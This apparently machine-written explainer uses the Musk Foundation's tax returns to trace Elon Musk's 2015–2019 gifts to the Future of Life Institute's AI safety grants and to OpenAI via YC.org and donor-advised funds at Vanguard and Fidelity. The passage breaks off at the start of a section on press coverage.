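# The Musk Foundation's tax returns as a record of Elon Musk's AI gifts, 2015–2019

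## What the foundation had to report, and what it filed

Elon Musk and his younger brother Kimbal set up the Musk Foundation, a private charitable foundation, around the start of 2002. Its website is a few lines of plain text naming five causes, the last of which is "development of safe artificial intelligence to benefit humanity". Musk was among the best-known donors to that cause in the second half of the 2010s. In 2015 he gave $10 million for a research program at the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of powerful technologies. From 2016 he gave money to OpenAI, which began as a nonprofit laboratory and which he later sued. Musk has given very different totals for his OpenAI donations. His foundation must publish a list of every grant it pays, so its tax returns offer a check on both gifts, but only a limited one.

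The foundation was tiny for most of its life. Musk seeded it with about $2 million of eBay shares after eBay bought PayPal, the payments company he had co-founded, according to a New York Times report that the Deccan Herald carried in March 2024. It has never hired staff. Kimbal Musk was secretary and treasurer in the early years. By 2020 Jared Birchall, who heads Musk's family office, held both posts, and he and Musk each reported working an hour a week without pay.

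### The parts of Form 990-PF

A US private foundation files Form 990-PF with the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) every year, and anyone may inspect it. According to the IRS's *Instructions for Form 990-PF*, foundations use the form to calculate the tax on their investment income and to report their charitable distributions and activities. Only a few of its many parts concern who gave what to whom.

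Part I lists the year's revenue and expenses. Its first line gives the contributions the foundation received, here the money or stock that Musk put in, and a later line gives the total grants paid out. Part II is the balance sheet, which lists assets at book value for the start and end of the year and at market value for the end. The gap between book and market value can be very large for a foundation that holds old Tesla shares.

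Near the back comes the list that reporters go to first. The foundation has to name each recipient and give the purpose of the grant and the amount. The list asks about ties to the foundation's managers or main donors only where the recipient is an individual, so a grant to an organization close to Musk needs no such note there. There are two such lists, one for grants paid during the year and one for grants approved for future payment. If a foundation commits itself to $10 million over three years and pays $3 million in the first, the $3 million belongs on the first list and the balance on the second. A promise that Musk made in public but the foundation never formally approved would appear on neither. (Part numbers have shifted since the 2010s. The section on officers, for instance, is Part VII now and was Part VIII on the foundation's 2015 return.)

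Schedule B, an attachment to the return, names the large donors. A private foundation's Schedule B is public, so InfluenceWatch, an online encyclopedia of nonprofits and their funders, could cite the schedules for 2012 to 2016 in describing Musk as the sole funder. Other charities file a different return, Form 990, and their Schedule B becomes public without the names. Readers therefore can't confirm who made a gift by checking the recipient's return, which can show a donation of several million dollars but not the donor's name.

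Form 990-PF doesn't show two kinds of gift. The first is anything Musk gave personally, in cash or in shares. These gifts don't appear in the foundation's filings, even when the press describes the money as coming from "Musk", and his individual tax returns are confidential. The second is any grant made with the foundation's money by an intermediary, meaning a charity or fund that passes money along. The foundation has to list only the first recipient. Its return shows a $10 million grant to YC.org, a nonprofit linked to the startup accelerator Y Combinator, but any grants YC.org made with that money would be listed on YC.org's own return.

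### The payout rule and donor-advised funds

US law requires a private foundation to distribute about 5% of its assets each year, and the foundation calculates the amount in several parts of the form. It averages the market value of its securities over the months of the year, adds its average cash and its other investment assets, subtracts certain debts and a small allowance for working cash, and takes 5% of the rest. After a deduction for taxes, the result is its "distributable amount". The foundation then compares this amount with its qualifying distributions, which are mostly grants to public charities. A surplus carries forward to later years. Inside Philanthropy's *Elon Musk Sent Most of His Charitable Dollars in 2022* noted that shortfalls are fairly common and that a foundation can make them up later. If it doesn't, it can owe a penalty tax of 30% of the remaining shortfall.

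Grantable's *Musk Foundation*, a database profile drawn from the returns, lists, for example, a distributable amount of $22,466,258 and grants paid of $23,614,189 for the year to June 2020. The grants exceeded the required minimum by a little over $1.1 million.

A foundation can also meet its payout requirement without any money reaching a working charity, usually by giving to a donor-advised fund. This is an account at a sponsoring charity, such as Fidelity Charitable or Vanguard Charitable. The donor contributes cash or stock, takes the tax deduction immediately, and can recommend grants from the account at any time. No law sets a minimum or a deadline for those grants. The sponsor's Form 990 lists the thousands of grants it paid, but not which account each came from. The business news site Quartz, which assembled nearly two decades of the Musk Foundation's filings in 2020, called these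 funds "essentially black boxes". It also noted that Musk's use of them was not unusual, since Mark Zuckerberg, Reed Hastings and Jack Dorsey all had such funds at a single sponsor in Silicon Valley.

A foundation's grant to a donor-advised fund counts toward its 5% payout requirement, because the fund's sponsor is legally a public charity. The law professor Ray Madoff, quoted in Nonprofit Quarterly (2019), argued that this defeats the purpose of the rule. Congress imposed the requirement in 1969 because it worried that donors were getting tax breaks long before the public got any benefit, and it stopped foundations from meeting the requirement by granting to one another. A grant to a donor-advised fund has much the same effect and remains legal. Madoff wanted Congress to stop such grants from counting, and also objected that a foundation can use them to hide where a gift came from.

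The second objection is the one that matters for tracing AI money. A foundation must declare on its return that it paid into a fund it advises, but the return doesn't show where the money goes next. A typical entry for Fidelity Charitable on the Musk Foundation's returns gives the purpose as "For public charity support", which would be equally true of a grant to an AI lab, a school or a hospital. A large payment into one of these funds therefore leaves open whether any of it later went to AI and, if so, when.

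### Which year, and which foundation

The foundation's accounting year ran from July to June, and a return takes its name from the year in which the period begins. The heading of the IRS's blank *Return of Private Foundation* (2019), for example, has a space for a tax year beginning in 2019 and ending in a later year. A gift that the foundation paid in January 2015 therefore belongs on the return for tax year 2014, which covers July 2014 to June 2015. Someone who looked for it on the 2015 return would not find it and might wrongly conclude that the foundation never made the gift.

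Secondary sources make this worse by dating things differently. Newspapers tend to use the calendar year. Databases often use the year in which the period ends, so Grantable's "2020" is tax year 2019. One article dates a Tesla gift to 2016 and another dates the same gift to "the year before" 2016, and each is correct under its own convention.

The returns also come out late. The foundation submitted its return for tax year 2019 on 14 May 2021 (Musk Foundation, 2021), ten and a half months after the year closed and close to the last date an extension allows. A grant from July 2019 therefore stayed out of public view for about 22 months. This lag helps explain why Quartz, writing in 2020, had nothing after tax year 2017.

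Two foundations have used the name Musk Foundation. They even share a post office box in Austin, so only the employer identification number (EIN, which the tax authority uses to identify an organization) tells them apart. The one that filed for all the years in question has the EIN 77-0587507. Musk's staff formed the other, with the EIN 85-2133087, in 2020. Its first filing, the Musk Foundation's *Return of Private Foundation*, covers 21 July to 31 December 2020. The old foundation continued in parallel until June 2021. In that last year it sold assets at a gain of about $61 million, and GrantExec's *Musk Foundation*, another database profile, puts its closing assets at zero. Presumably the new foundation took over what was left. The new one is the multibillion-dollar charity of recent headlines, and its returns contain nothing about 2014 to 2019.

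### The record from 2014 to 2019

Almost every figure in the table below comes from someone else's reading of the returns, and the table labels each one by source. "Press" covers news outlets and reference sites, "database" covers companies that extract data from electronic filings, and "derived" means that the figure, or its year, was worked out from the others using arithmetic or dates. The blanks fall mostly in tax years 2014, 2017 and 2018, for which Siviq's *Elon Musk*, a database listing returns by officer, has no filing from the old foundation.

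| Tax year | Contributions in | Year-end assets | Grants paid | Number of grants | Largest known recipients |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 (to June 2015) | | about $57,000 (press) | | | Sierra Club Foundation, $250,000 (press, year uncertain) |
| 2015 (to June 2016) | about $254.6 million (press) | | $37,500 (derived) | 3 (derived) | |
| 2016 (to June 2017) | | | $47.8 million (press) | 2 (press) | Vanguard Charitable, $37.8 million (press); YC.org, $10 million (press, year derived) |
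| 2017 (to June 2018) | | | about $17 million (derived) | | Fidelity Charitable, about $12 million (derived) |
| 2018 (to June 2019) | | | | | Schools in Flint, Michigan, about $1 million (press, year derived) |
| 2019 (to June 2020) | about $4.1 million (derived) | $11,903,899 at book value (database) | $23,614,189 (database) | 10 (database) | Fidelity Charitable, $19 million to $21 million (derived); Wikimedia Foundation, $1 million (database, year derived) |

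Before the Tesla gift, the foundation had almost no money. Quartz reported assets of $57,000 in 2015, presumably at the end of tax year 2014, the only tax year that ended in 2015. The New York Times found $40,121 in the bank for 2014, which may be the balance a year earlier. By Quartz's count, grants averaged $493,801 a year from 2002 to 2015, or roughly $6.9 million over fourteen years. The median grant across all the filings Quartz collected was $10,000.

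On 19 May 2016, near the end of tax year 2015, Musk gave the foundation 1.2 million Tesla shares. The Outline's *Why did Elon Musk stash a quarter-billion dollars of Tesla stock* took the date from the tax filings and valued the shares at $254,454,000. InfluenceWatch, citing the same year's return, gives $254,614,000. The higher figure is most likely the total of all contributions that year, including $160,000 in other gifts. It doesn't work out to a sensible share price, whereas the lower figure comes to exactly $212.045 a share. The half cent can result from averaging the day's high and low prices, as the tax rules require for donated stock.

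A donor of appreciated stock deducts its full market value and pays no capital gains tax on the increase. The Outline speculated that a pending divorce and an upcoming sale of new Tesla shares also influenced the timing. InfluenceWatch later repeated the divorce theory somewhat more firmly. Foundations don't report a donor's motive on Form 990-PF, so the filings can't confirm or rule out these explanations.

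After the gift, the payout rule required the foundation to distribute about $12.7 million a year (five percent of $254 million), more than it had paid out in its entire history. In tax year 2016 it made two grants. The larger one alone, to Vanguard Charitable, was worth nearly three years of that minimum at the shares' original value.

Quartz put Musk's total contributions to the foundation at "at least" $257 million. If that was the full total, contributions outside tax year 2015 came to about $2.4 million, which suggests that the blank contribution cells for 2014, 2016 and 2017 stand for small sums. But the total looks low, because it would be hard to pay for about $6.9 million in early grants out of $2.4 million unless the eBay shares gained a lot of value or Musk added money along the way.

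The count of three grants for tax year 2015 comes from subtraction. Another database, Intellispect's *Musk Foundation*, lists 19 grants since 2016, totaling $73,114,311. Subtracting the two grants from tax year 2016, the ten from 2019 and the four from 2020 leaves three grants worth $37,500. Such a round remainder is good evidence that the figures are consistent. The subtraction also shows that the database total omits grants from tax years 2017 and 2018, so $73 million understates the old foundation's giving since 2016.

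The estimate for 2017 is looser. Quartz reports that the foundation paid out $65 million between 2016 and 2018, of which $47.8 million went out in tax year 2016, and that Vanguard and Fidelity together received about $50 million, of which Vanguard's share was $37.8 million. Both totals are rounded, so amounts calculated by subtracting from them could be off by a million dollars or so. The Flint money belongs to tax year 2018 because Musk first took up the city's water crisis on Twitter in July 2018 and the foundation listed no more gifts there after mid-2019. The foundation may well have made much bigger grants that year than those to the Flint schools, since the payout rule was in force and it had a quarter of a billion dollars in donated stock.

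Tax year 2019 is the best documented. The foundation's reported assets of $11.9 million must be book value, not market value. Its distributable amount of $22.5 million is 5% of about $450 million, so its investments must have averaged at least that much over the year, nearly forty times the reported assets. The return also lists an unrealized gain of $16,486,761 on a stock transfer, as one would expect if the foundation had given away shares that it carried on its books at far below their market price.

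Grantable reports revenue of $16,600,467 and net investment income of $12,483,437 for that year. Expenses other than grants were about $50,000, so roughly $4.1 million of the revenue did not come from investments, and a contribution is the most likely source. The recipients also have to be partly inferred. Impala's *Musk Foundation*, which appears to rest on the same incomplete set of returns as Intellispect, lists $20.7 million in total grants to Fidelity, and at most $1.4 million of that can belong to the following year. Fidelity therefore received more than four-fifths of the $23.6 million the foundation paid out between July 2019 and June 2020.

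## The $10 million for the Future of Life Institute

In January 2015 Musk took part in a Future of Life Institute conference in Puerto Rico on the future of AI. On 15 January the institute announced that he "has decided to donate $10M" for a research program on keeping AI beneficial. *Elon Musk donates $10M to keep AI beneficial* (Siegel, 2015), posted on the robotics site Robohub, quotes Musk as saying "I'm today committing $10M". Neither phrase describes a completed payment. A week later Galef (2015) wrote on the institute's website, in *Elon Musk donates $10M to our research program*, that Musk "has decided to donate" and called the gift a "pledge". Only CSER (2015), a Cambridge University research centre that Musk advised, wrote that he "has provided" the money. None of these notices mentions the Musk Foundation.

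A payment in the weeks after the announcement would fall in the foundation's tax year 2014, but Musk may have paid later or in instalments. Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker that later added money to the program, reported that Musk's share of the first round was capped at $6 million and had to be paid out at $2 million a year for three years. The institute's staff reviewed that account before publication. The schedule applied to payments to researchers, so Musk could still have given the institute everything at the start. The foundation's returns therefore need checking for $10 million, for $6 million and for instalments of about $2 million.

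### What the foundation could afford

The foundation's total giving, as counted from its returns, is too small to include the $10 million gift. Quartz counted roughly $6.9 million from the foundation's creation to 2015, about $3 million less than this one gift. The Daily Caller News Foundation's *Funding For Elon Musk's Secret Foundation* relays the Guardian's own count of more than $54 million in 15 years. Subtracting the $47.8 million that the foundation paid to Vanguard Charitable and YC.org in tax year 2016 leaves a little over $6 million for all other recipients. Because the two counts agree, an arithmetical error is unlikely, but they rest on the same returns and could both be missing the same one.

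The $6.9 million can't include a payment of $6 million, because that would leave only about $900,000 for all other charities over fourteen years, and they received more. Kitchen Community, a gardening charity that Kimbal Musk heads, got nearly $500,000. Five other grants that InfluenceWatch lists, from $45,980 for the environmental group Global Green to $250,000 for the Sierra Club Foundation, bring the total to almost $1.1 million.

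These totals could include instalments of $2 million, so they need checking year by year. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Grants Timeline* (2015), the researchers' grants began on 1 September 2015, early in tax year 2015. The foundation had almost no assets until it received the Tesla shares the following May, so it is very hard to see how it could have paid $2 million in September. The three grants it made in tax year 2015 were far too small to be such an instalment, and both of its grants in tax year 2016 went to other recipients.

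The evidence for tax year 2014 is weaker. The foundation held so little cash that Musk would have had to send it the $2 million first. By The Guardian's count, he gave it just over $3.1 million in total between 2007 and 2014, so a gift of that size would have been very unusual. InfluenceWatch's profile of the foundation cites returns from 2005 to 2016 and names grants as small as $2,500, but doesn't mention the institute.

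Tax year 2017 has the most room for an instalment of the $10 million. Quartz's $65 million for the three years to mid-2018, minus the payments already accounted for, leaves about $5 million that year for recipients other than Fidelity Charitable. Quartz also calculated that YC.org and the two donor-advised funds had received 86% of all the foundation's giving, which would put the remainder at about $3 million instead. Either figure could include a $2 million instalment. Foundation money could also have reached the program through the account at Vanguard Charitable, which had $37.8 million to give away from tax year 2016 on.

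The foundation almost certainly did not pay the $10 million in 2015, but it may have covered some later payments. The return for tax year 2014 would overturn this conclusion if it listed a grant to the institute or a large one to the Silicon Valley Community Foundation, the charity that handled the grants. An entry among the grants approved for future payment would at least show that the foundation had taken on Musk's promise.

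### The fund in Silicon Valley

The Future of Life Institute planned to make the grants through a donor-advised fund at the Silicon Valley Community Foundation, a public charity that hosts many such funds, according to its call for proposals, *Grants RFP Overview* (2015). The institute would collect applications, send them to expert reviewers and advise the fund on which to support, although the donor usually does the advising. The fund would make the grants and deal with the universities' administrators, while the institute followed the research through progress reports.

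The plan went ahead. In its annual report for 2015, *Making a Difference*, the Future of Life Institute thanked the community foundation for managing "the donor advised fund that has enabled our grantmaking". It also thanked Musk for the donation that made the program possible, but didn't specify whether he had paid into the fund himself.

If he did, the gift is almost untraceable, since the community foundation's public return would neither name him nor tie the grants to a particular account. The institute's own return might not include the money at all. Its yearly totals, from ProPublica's *Future Of Life Institute*, a digest of its Form 990s, point in that direction:

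| Calendar year | Revenue | Expenses |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 | $201,329 | $22,410 |
| 2015 | $2,107,287 | $1,704,686 |
| 2016 | $3,291,262 | $2,713,185 |
| 2017 | $2,305,931 | $1,952,106 |
| 2018 | $2,720,278 | $2,991,793 |

The institute's revenue from all donors over the five years was $10.6 million, barely more than Musk's $10 million pledge. Under standard accounting rules, a charity records an unconditional promise as revenue in the year it receives the promise. A firm pledge of $10 million would normally have produced one year of very high revenue, but the institute had no such year.

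In 2015, Open Philanthropy gave the institute $1,186,000 for the same program. If the institute booked that grant as 2015 revenue, only $921,287 came from all other sources, less than half of a $2 million instalment. In that case, at least part of Musk's first-year money must have gone somewhere other than the institute's accounts.

The spending figures follow a similar pattern. The institute's annual report puts its 2015 spending at $2.9 million, which is $1.2 million more than the expenses on its Form 990. Payments from the Silicon Valley fund would explain the gap, since the institute could fairly describe them as part of its program even though they were legally the community foundation's grants. Research grants made up 89% of the $2.9 million, or about $2.6 million, and the remaining $0.3 million or so covered conferences, outreach and similar costs. Subtracting that $0.3 million from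 the Form 990 expenses suggests that about $1.4 million in research grants went through the institute's own books. This is close to the amount Open Philanthropy gave, so perhaps its money went through the institute and Musk's through the fund, though the match is too loose to prove it.

The institute's revenue exceeded $2.3 million each year from 2016 to 2018. This is consistent with instalments of $2 million from Musk, and he or the fund may have started paying the institute directly. The public returns don't name donors, so there is no way to tell.

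The grantees' acknowledgments don't show which route the money took either. The University of Oxford's *Elon Musk funds Oxford and Cambridge University research* (2015) describes a £1 million grant from the institute, with funding from Open Philanthropy and Musk. Grace's *New funding for AI Impacts* (2015) attributes the $49,310 received by AI Impacts, a small research project on the future of AI, to the same two funders. Neither notice mentions the Silicon Valley fund or the Musk Foundation.

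### What the money paid for

The call for proposals set aside about $6 million of the $10 million for a first round. About 300 researchers and groups applied, asking for $105 million. Howie Lempel of Open Philanthropy read the initial applications with help from Dario Amodei, then a technical adviser there and now the head of Anthropic. They concluded that $6 million would force the institute to turn down promising work. Around May 2015, Open Philanthropy told the institute to expect at least $1 million. Its representatives attended the final review meeting in late June, and Open Philanthropy settled on $1,186,000, enough to fund every proposal the panel had judged to be among the strongest.

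The extra money also solved a problem with Musk's terms. If one-year projects had taken $300,000 of the first year's $2 million, only $1.7 million of work would have continued into each of the next two years, and $600,000 would have gone unused. Open Philanthropy thought it essentially impossible for the institute to spend the whole $6 million under those terms if it funded any short projects. Its own grant had no such restriction, and many applicants also agreed to lengthen their projects.

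On 1 July the institute named 37 winning teams. Its announcement, *$11M AI safety research program launched*, put the awards at about $7 million. The institute reserved "the remaining $4M of the Musk-backed program" for the areas that turned out to be most promising. The $11 million in the title is Musk's pledge plus Open Philanthropy's grant, rounded down.

The largest grant by far was $1.5 million for a center on AI strategy under the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom, and the smallest was $20,000. Stuart Russell at Berkeley received $342,727 to study how machines could learn human values. According to Open Philanthropy's later review, the institute reported that the program had produced 43 peer-reviewed papers and that grantees had organized or attended 87 workshops. Open Philanthropy thought its own money had added relatively little to these results, since the program would have gone ahead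 without it.

The institute's annual report gives a total of $7.1 million for this first round, while an archived reference entry, *Future of Life Institute*, gives $6.5 million. The 37 amounts in the annual report add up to $6,704,830. If Open Philanthropy's $1,186,000 went entirely to grants, Musk's share was $5,518,830, about $480,000 below the $6 million ceiling. The difference might have gone on fees, or the institute might have kept it in reserve.

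A second round of grants followed in 2018. *$2 Million Donated to Keep Artificial General Intelligence Beneficial and Robust* (Conn, 2018) reported ten grants worth $2 million and described the money as a donation from Musk. The money most likely came out of the original pledge rather than a new gift, because the Future of Life Institute described the competition in its call for applications as the second round of the program it had announced in January 2015.

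That brings the awards from Musk's money to about $7.5 million, or $8 million if the first round eventually used its full allowance. No published round accounts for the other $2 million to $2.5 million. Some of it may have gone to existing grantees. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Grants F.A.Q* (2015), a committee would review multi-year projects annually and could end, cut, renew or increase their funding, so the amounts researchers finally received may differ from the awards on the 2015 list. It is also possible that Musk never paid the full $10 million, since the institute's reports list its awards but not how much it received from him.

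### Why some sources credit the foundation

Inside Philanthropy's profile of the Musk Foundation states that the foundation donated $10 million to the institute in 2015. Just before this, the profile refers to "tax records" as evidence of the foundation's support for science, but it cites no return for the gift, and the totals in the foundation's returns contradict the claim. The profile also mixes the foundation's grants with promises and donations that it credits to Musk, such as a $100 million prize for carbon capture that he announced on Twitter, so it may have treated the two as one donor. The Future of Life Institute's *Finances* page names Musk, not his foundation, as the funder of its first grant program.

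The foundation did give to the institute later. *Elon Musk gave $5.7 billion to charity last year* (Alexander, 2022), drawing on a tax filing that Bloomberg had obtained, reported a $4 million grant, part of about $160 million that the foundation sent to nonprofits in 2021. The payment must have come from the new Musk Foundation or from the final months of the old one, and Intellispect's list of the old one's last four grants, to June 2021, doesn't include the institute. The institute's return can't confirm the gift, because $4 million is only about 0.6% of the $670.5 million in contributions it reported for 2021, the year of a huge donation from the programmer Vitalik Buterin.

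Someone who saw the institute among the foundation's recipients in 2021 could easily assume that the earlier gift also came from the foundation. This may have helped the mistake spread, but it doesn't explain Inside Philanthropy's figure of $10 million or its date of 2015, both of which match Musk's announcement.

Alexander's report doesn't link the $4 million grant of 2021 to the old pledge. The amount matches what the institute had held back in 2015, but about half of that reserve had already gone to the ten projects of 2018.

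## The money for OpenAI

No published account of the foundation's returns for tax years 2015 to 2019 lists a grant to OpenAI. The return for tax year 2016 comes closest, with grants of $10 million to YC.org and $37,798,322 (InfluenceWatch's figure) to Vanguard Charitable. Nonprofit Quarterly described the Vanguard payment as money to establish a donor-advised fund. Press accounts don't quote the foundation's stated purpose for the YC.org grant.

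A direct grant in one of the other years is unlikely, but the summaries can't exclude it. Impala lists Vanguard, Fidelity and the Wikimedia Foundation among the old foundation's largest recipients, but not OpenAI. It also omits YC.org, so OpenAI's absence proves little. Grantable shows two grants of between $1 million and $5 million in tax year 2019, and Wikimedia accounts for only one of them. The summary judgment order in Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, available on the legal site FindLaw, is better evidence. It describes his donations as passing first through YC.org and later through donor-advised funds at Vanguard and Fidelity.

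### What YC.org was

Two nonprofits with similar names grew out of Y Combinator, which Sam Altman ran at the time. YC Research was meant to work on long-term problems and give away its intellectual property. Altman started it with $10 million of his own money, according to The Verge's *Y Combinator is launching its own in-house moonshot group* (2015). YC.org was a separate charity that made grants and had no employees. Quartz called YC.org "a research group", which fits YC Research better.

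YC.org and Y Combinator Research Inc appear as separate organizations in the tax returns. YC.org's return for 2016, as extracted by Siviq, lists Y Combinator Research as a grantee. Y Combinator Research filed its own returns and had paid researchers on staff. The database Cause IQ lists it as Open Research Lab.

Altman was YC.org's chief executive and sat on OpenAI's board, and Chris Clark was YC.org's treasurer and OpenAI's chief operating officer. The foundation's grant therefore went to a charity whose leaders had strong reason to pass it on to OpenAI.

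The money went through an established charity because of OpenAI's tax status. OpenAI applied to the IRS for recognition as a charity in 2016, according to *Documents show OpenAI's long journey from nonprofit to $157B valued company*, an Associated Press story reposted by WebJosh. It could accept money before the IRS decided. In its registration with California's charity regulator, OpenAI (2017) gave 7 January 2016 as the date it first received assets, and its IRS application listed a $10 million loan from Altman. But a private foundation that gives money to an organization without this recognition generally has to monitor the spending and report on it, so an established charity was a more convenient recipient.

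The court order calls YC.org OpenAI's fiscal sponsor, a charity that accepts donations for a project that lacks its own tax exemption and passes them along. According to the order, Musk donated through YC.org on OpenAI's instructions. Before he donated, YC.org assured him that it would "be able to grant funds to OpenAI via the sponsorship arrangement".

### Following the $10 million

The amounts on OpenAI's side come from ProPublica's *Openai Inc*. The last column is a subtraction.

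| Calendar year | Contributions to YC.org | YC.org's grants to OpenAI | All contributions to OpenAI | OpenAI's contributions from elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | $16,563,493 | $10,000,000 | $13,784,637 | $3,784,637 |
| 2017 | $16,103,500 | $16,028,500 | $33,228,555 | $17,200,055 |
| 2018 | | | $49,917,797 | |
| 2019 | $10,000 | under $3,000, if any | $33,580,000 | about $33.6 million |

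The foundation's return shows that it paid YC.org $10 million, and YC.org's return shows that it paid OpenAI $10 million in 2016 for "General Support". OpenAI's own return is consistent with that payment but lists no donors. None of the three returns connects the two payments, and YC.org had other income that year, so the connection has to be inferred from the matching amounts.

YC.org received $16,527,500 in cash in 2016. If the foundation's $10 million was part of this, YC.org had only $6,527,500 from everyone else. It couldn't have paid OpenAI $10 million out of that, so at least $3,472,500 of the foundation's money must have gone to OpenAI.

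The real figure is very likely the full $10 million. The $6,527,500 from other donors exactly matches what YC.org gave Y Combinator Research over two years, which was $1,000,000 in 2016 and $5,527,500 in 2017, according to Siviq's extract of the second return. YC.org's income in 2017 was exactly $75,000 more than its grant to OpenAI that year, and it spent $64,294 on things other than grants over the two years. YC.org apparently kept each project's money separate and passed all of it on, as a fiscal sponsor should. If so, donors gave YC.org exactly $10 million for OpenAI in 2016.

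YC.org's returns also give a clue to the size of the largest gifts it received. On Schedule A of Form 990, a charity shows how much of its support comes from the general public. It must leave out the part of any private donor's gifts that exceeds 2% of its total support, although gifts from most other public charities count in full. On its 2017 schedule, which covers both years, YC.org left out $10,193,320, and the 2% limit was $653,340. Adding the limit back once for each donor who exceeded it gives those donors' total gifts. The total is $11.5 million if there were two donors, but not a round number if there were one or three, so there were probably two. The Musk Foundation's $10 million grant fell within those two years, so the foundation should be one of them, which leaves $1.5 million for the other.

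The schedule for 2016 alone fits less well. It leaves out only $837,460, which by the same method means two donors who gave $1.5 million in total. That is too little to include a private donor who gave $10 million. Taken at face value, this would mean that the foundation paid YC.org in the first half of 2017, still within its 2016 tax year, and that someone else supplied the $10 million OpenAI got in 2016.

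An error on the 2016 schedule is more likely. According to the court order, Musk gave $5 million a quarter from 2016 to 2017, at first through YC.org. Even one such payment from the foundation in 2016 would have exceeded the limit by far more than $837,460. He could not have sent $5 million to OpenAI by another route that year, since all its other contributions totaled $3.8 million. New charities don't have to pass the public support test in their first five years, so a mistake would not have affected YC.org's status. The 2017 return is marked as amended, and whoever prepared it may have noticed the problem.

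If the foundation's money did arrive in 2016, the $16 million that YC.org sent OpenAI in 2017 came mostly from other sources. Most of it must have come from public charities, including sponsors of donor-advised funds, or from donors who each stayed under the limit. It would take more than twenty such donors, each giving $653,340, to supply that much. Some of the money could have been Musk's, if one of his funds paid YC.org.

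YC.org did little more as an intermediary after that. It had $11,331 in cash at the end of 2017, and its operating budget for 2019 was $2,900, according to Impala.

### The Vanguard and Fidelity transfers

The foundation's known transfers to Vanguard and Fidelity came to about $70 million by June 2020, seven times the YC.org grant. The odd amount of the Vanguard transfer suggests that the foundation gave Tesla shares, valued at the day's price, rather than cash. The foundation must have paid YC.org in cash, because the only non-cash gift on YC.org's books was a prototype self-driving car worth $35,993.

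According to the court order, Musk gave through funds at both sponsors once OpenAI had its exemption. Nobody could have established this from the public returns. If Vanguard Charitable's return listed a $5 million grant to OpenAI in 2017, for example, the grant would match one of Musk's quarterly payments and fit within the $17.2 million that OpenAI received that year from sources other than YC.org. But many other donors have accounts at Vanguard Charitable, and OpenAI's other rich backers might have been among them. Even OpenAI's unredacted return would probably name Vanguard Charitable as the donor, because it legally made the grant.

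Quartz, InfluenceWatch and Nonprofit Quarterly discuss the foundation's transfers to these funds, but none reports an amount or a year for a grant from either sponsor to OpenAI. Given OpenAI's totals, direct grants from the two sponsors together can't have exceeded $3.8 million in 2016 or $17.2 million in 2017. By the court's figures, Musk's cash gifts apart from the YC.org grant came to roughly $15 million. If all of this reached OpenAI directly in 2017, it made up nearly nine-tenths of what OpenAI received that year from sources other than YC.org.

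The Vanguard account could have paid the $15 million more than twice over. This doesn't prove that the money originally came from the foundation, because Musk could have put personal money into an account at either sponsor.

### What Musk gave outside the foundation

OpenAI's returns would include any personal gifts from Musk only in the totals, so identifying them involves guesswork. In its 2018 return, for example, OpenAI reported receiving $20 million that a donor had pledged in 2017 and a single gift of publicly traded securities worth $5,005,426, according to Siviq's *Openai Foundation Fka Openai Inc*. Musk left the board on 21 February 2018, and OpenAI announced that he would continue to donate.

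The $20 million can't have been Musk's, because together with the YC.org grant and the office rent it would exceed the roughly $38 million that the court order gives as his total. The securities are harder to rule out, since they were worth almost exactly one quarterly payment. But according to the order, Musk made the quarterly payments in 2016 and 2017 and was giving through funds by the end, so the securities more likely came from another donor.

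The rent was the largest item of this kind. According to the court order, it totaled $12.7 million from September 2016 to September 2020, or about $3.2 million a year. No known entry on the foundation's returns matches it. OpenAI reported occupancy costs of $2,270,548 for 2018, well below that average. Perhaps the rent rose over time, or perhaps some of it was paid directly to the landlord and never recorded in OpenAI's accounts. The returns don't show who paid the landlord or whether OpenAI counted the rent as a contribution.

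Musk also gave things other than money. In 2017 he offered free Teslas to Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's research director, and to others there, according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk Put on Defensive Over His Financial Commitment to OpenAI* (2026). He testified that he had paid full price for the cars. A car for an employee is a gift to that person, so it wouldn't normally appear as a contribution to OpenAI, let alone as a grant by the foundation. Musk also told the court that he had contributed his ideas and reputation, which a tax return would not record.

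### The dispute over grants to donor-advised funds

Ruth McCambridge, the editor of Nonprofit Quarterly, criticized the Vanguard transfer soon after the press found it. She repeated Madoff's two objections, that such transfers defeat the payout rule and conceal the source of a gift. She added that they can shield later grants from scrutiny for self-dealing (deals that benefit a foundation's own insiders). She thought the case would help critics who, like Madoff, wanted tighter rules.

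The foundation relied heavily on such transfers to meet its minimum distributions. In tax year 2016, the YC.org grant alone would have fallen about $2.7 million short of the roughly $12.7 million required. In tax year 2019, the foundation had to distribute $22.5 million, and its grants to recipients other than Fidelity totaled at most $4.3 million.

The practice is usually defended as legal and common. According to InfluenceWatch, The Guardian's investigation in January 2019 found nothing illegal in the foundation's payments, and the charity experts it consulted considered many of them within charitable norms. Quartz also considered the practice ordinary. It reported in 2020 that politicians in Washington and California had proposed tighter rules but that the bills had stalled.

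This is a defense against an accusation of lawbreaking, but McCambridge and Madoff were objecting to what the law allows. The OpenAI gifts support only part of their case. Musk's funds evidently paid OpenAI within a year or so of the Vanguard transfer, so that share of the money did not sit idle for long. The critics were right about secrecy, because only a lawsuit revealed that these funds had supported OpenAI.

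Musk's newer foundation has also made gifts to Fidelity funds. Fortune (2023) found one among its grants for 2022, and Novaknown's *The World's Richest Man Gives Away Less Than You Do* (2026) reports another, of $35 million, for 2024. The 2024 gift was about 7% of that year's $474.3 million in giving, compared with roughly four-fifths in tax years 2016 and 2019. Novaknown mainly criticizes a different gift, $369.95 million to a nonprofit that is registered as a school and run by Musk's family office.

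Madoff's reform would not have affected the YC.org grant, because YC.org was an ordinary public charity and reported no donor-advised funds. The grant was nevertheless much easier to trace, since YC.org had to list its own grants and made only two in 2016.

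## How reporters and litigants used the returns

### The Guardian's search for conflicts of interest

The Guardian went through the foundation's returns in January 2019, mainly to see who benefited from its grants. Several recipients had ties to Musk or his family. According to Nonprofit Quarterly's summary, they included a school his children attended, his brother's charity and an art project at Burning Man, his favorite festival. The foundation also paid $75,000 to Angelenos Against Gridlock, which campaigned for improvements to Interstate 405, the highway Musk took from his home in Bel-Air to SpaceX, his rocket company.

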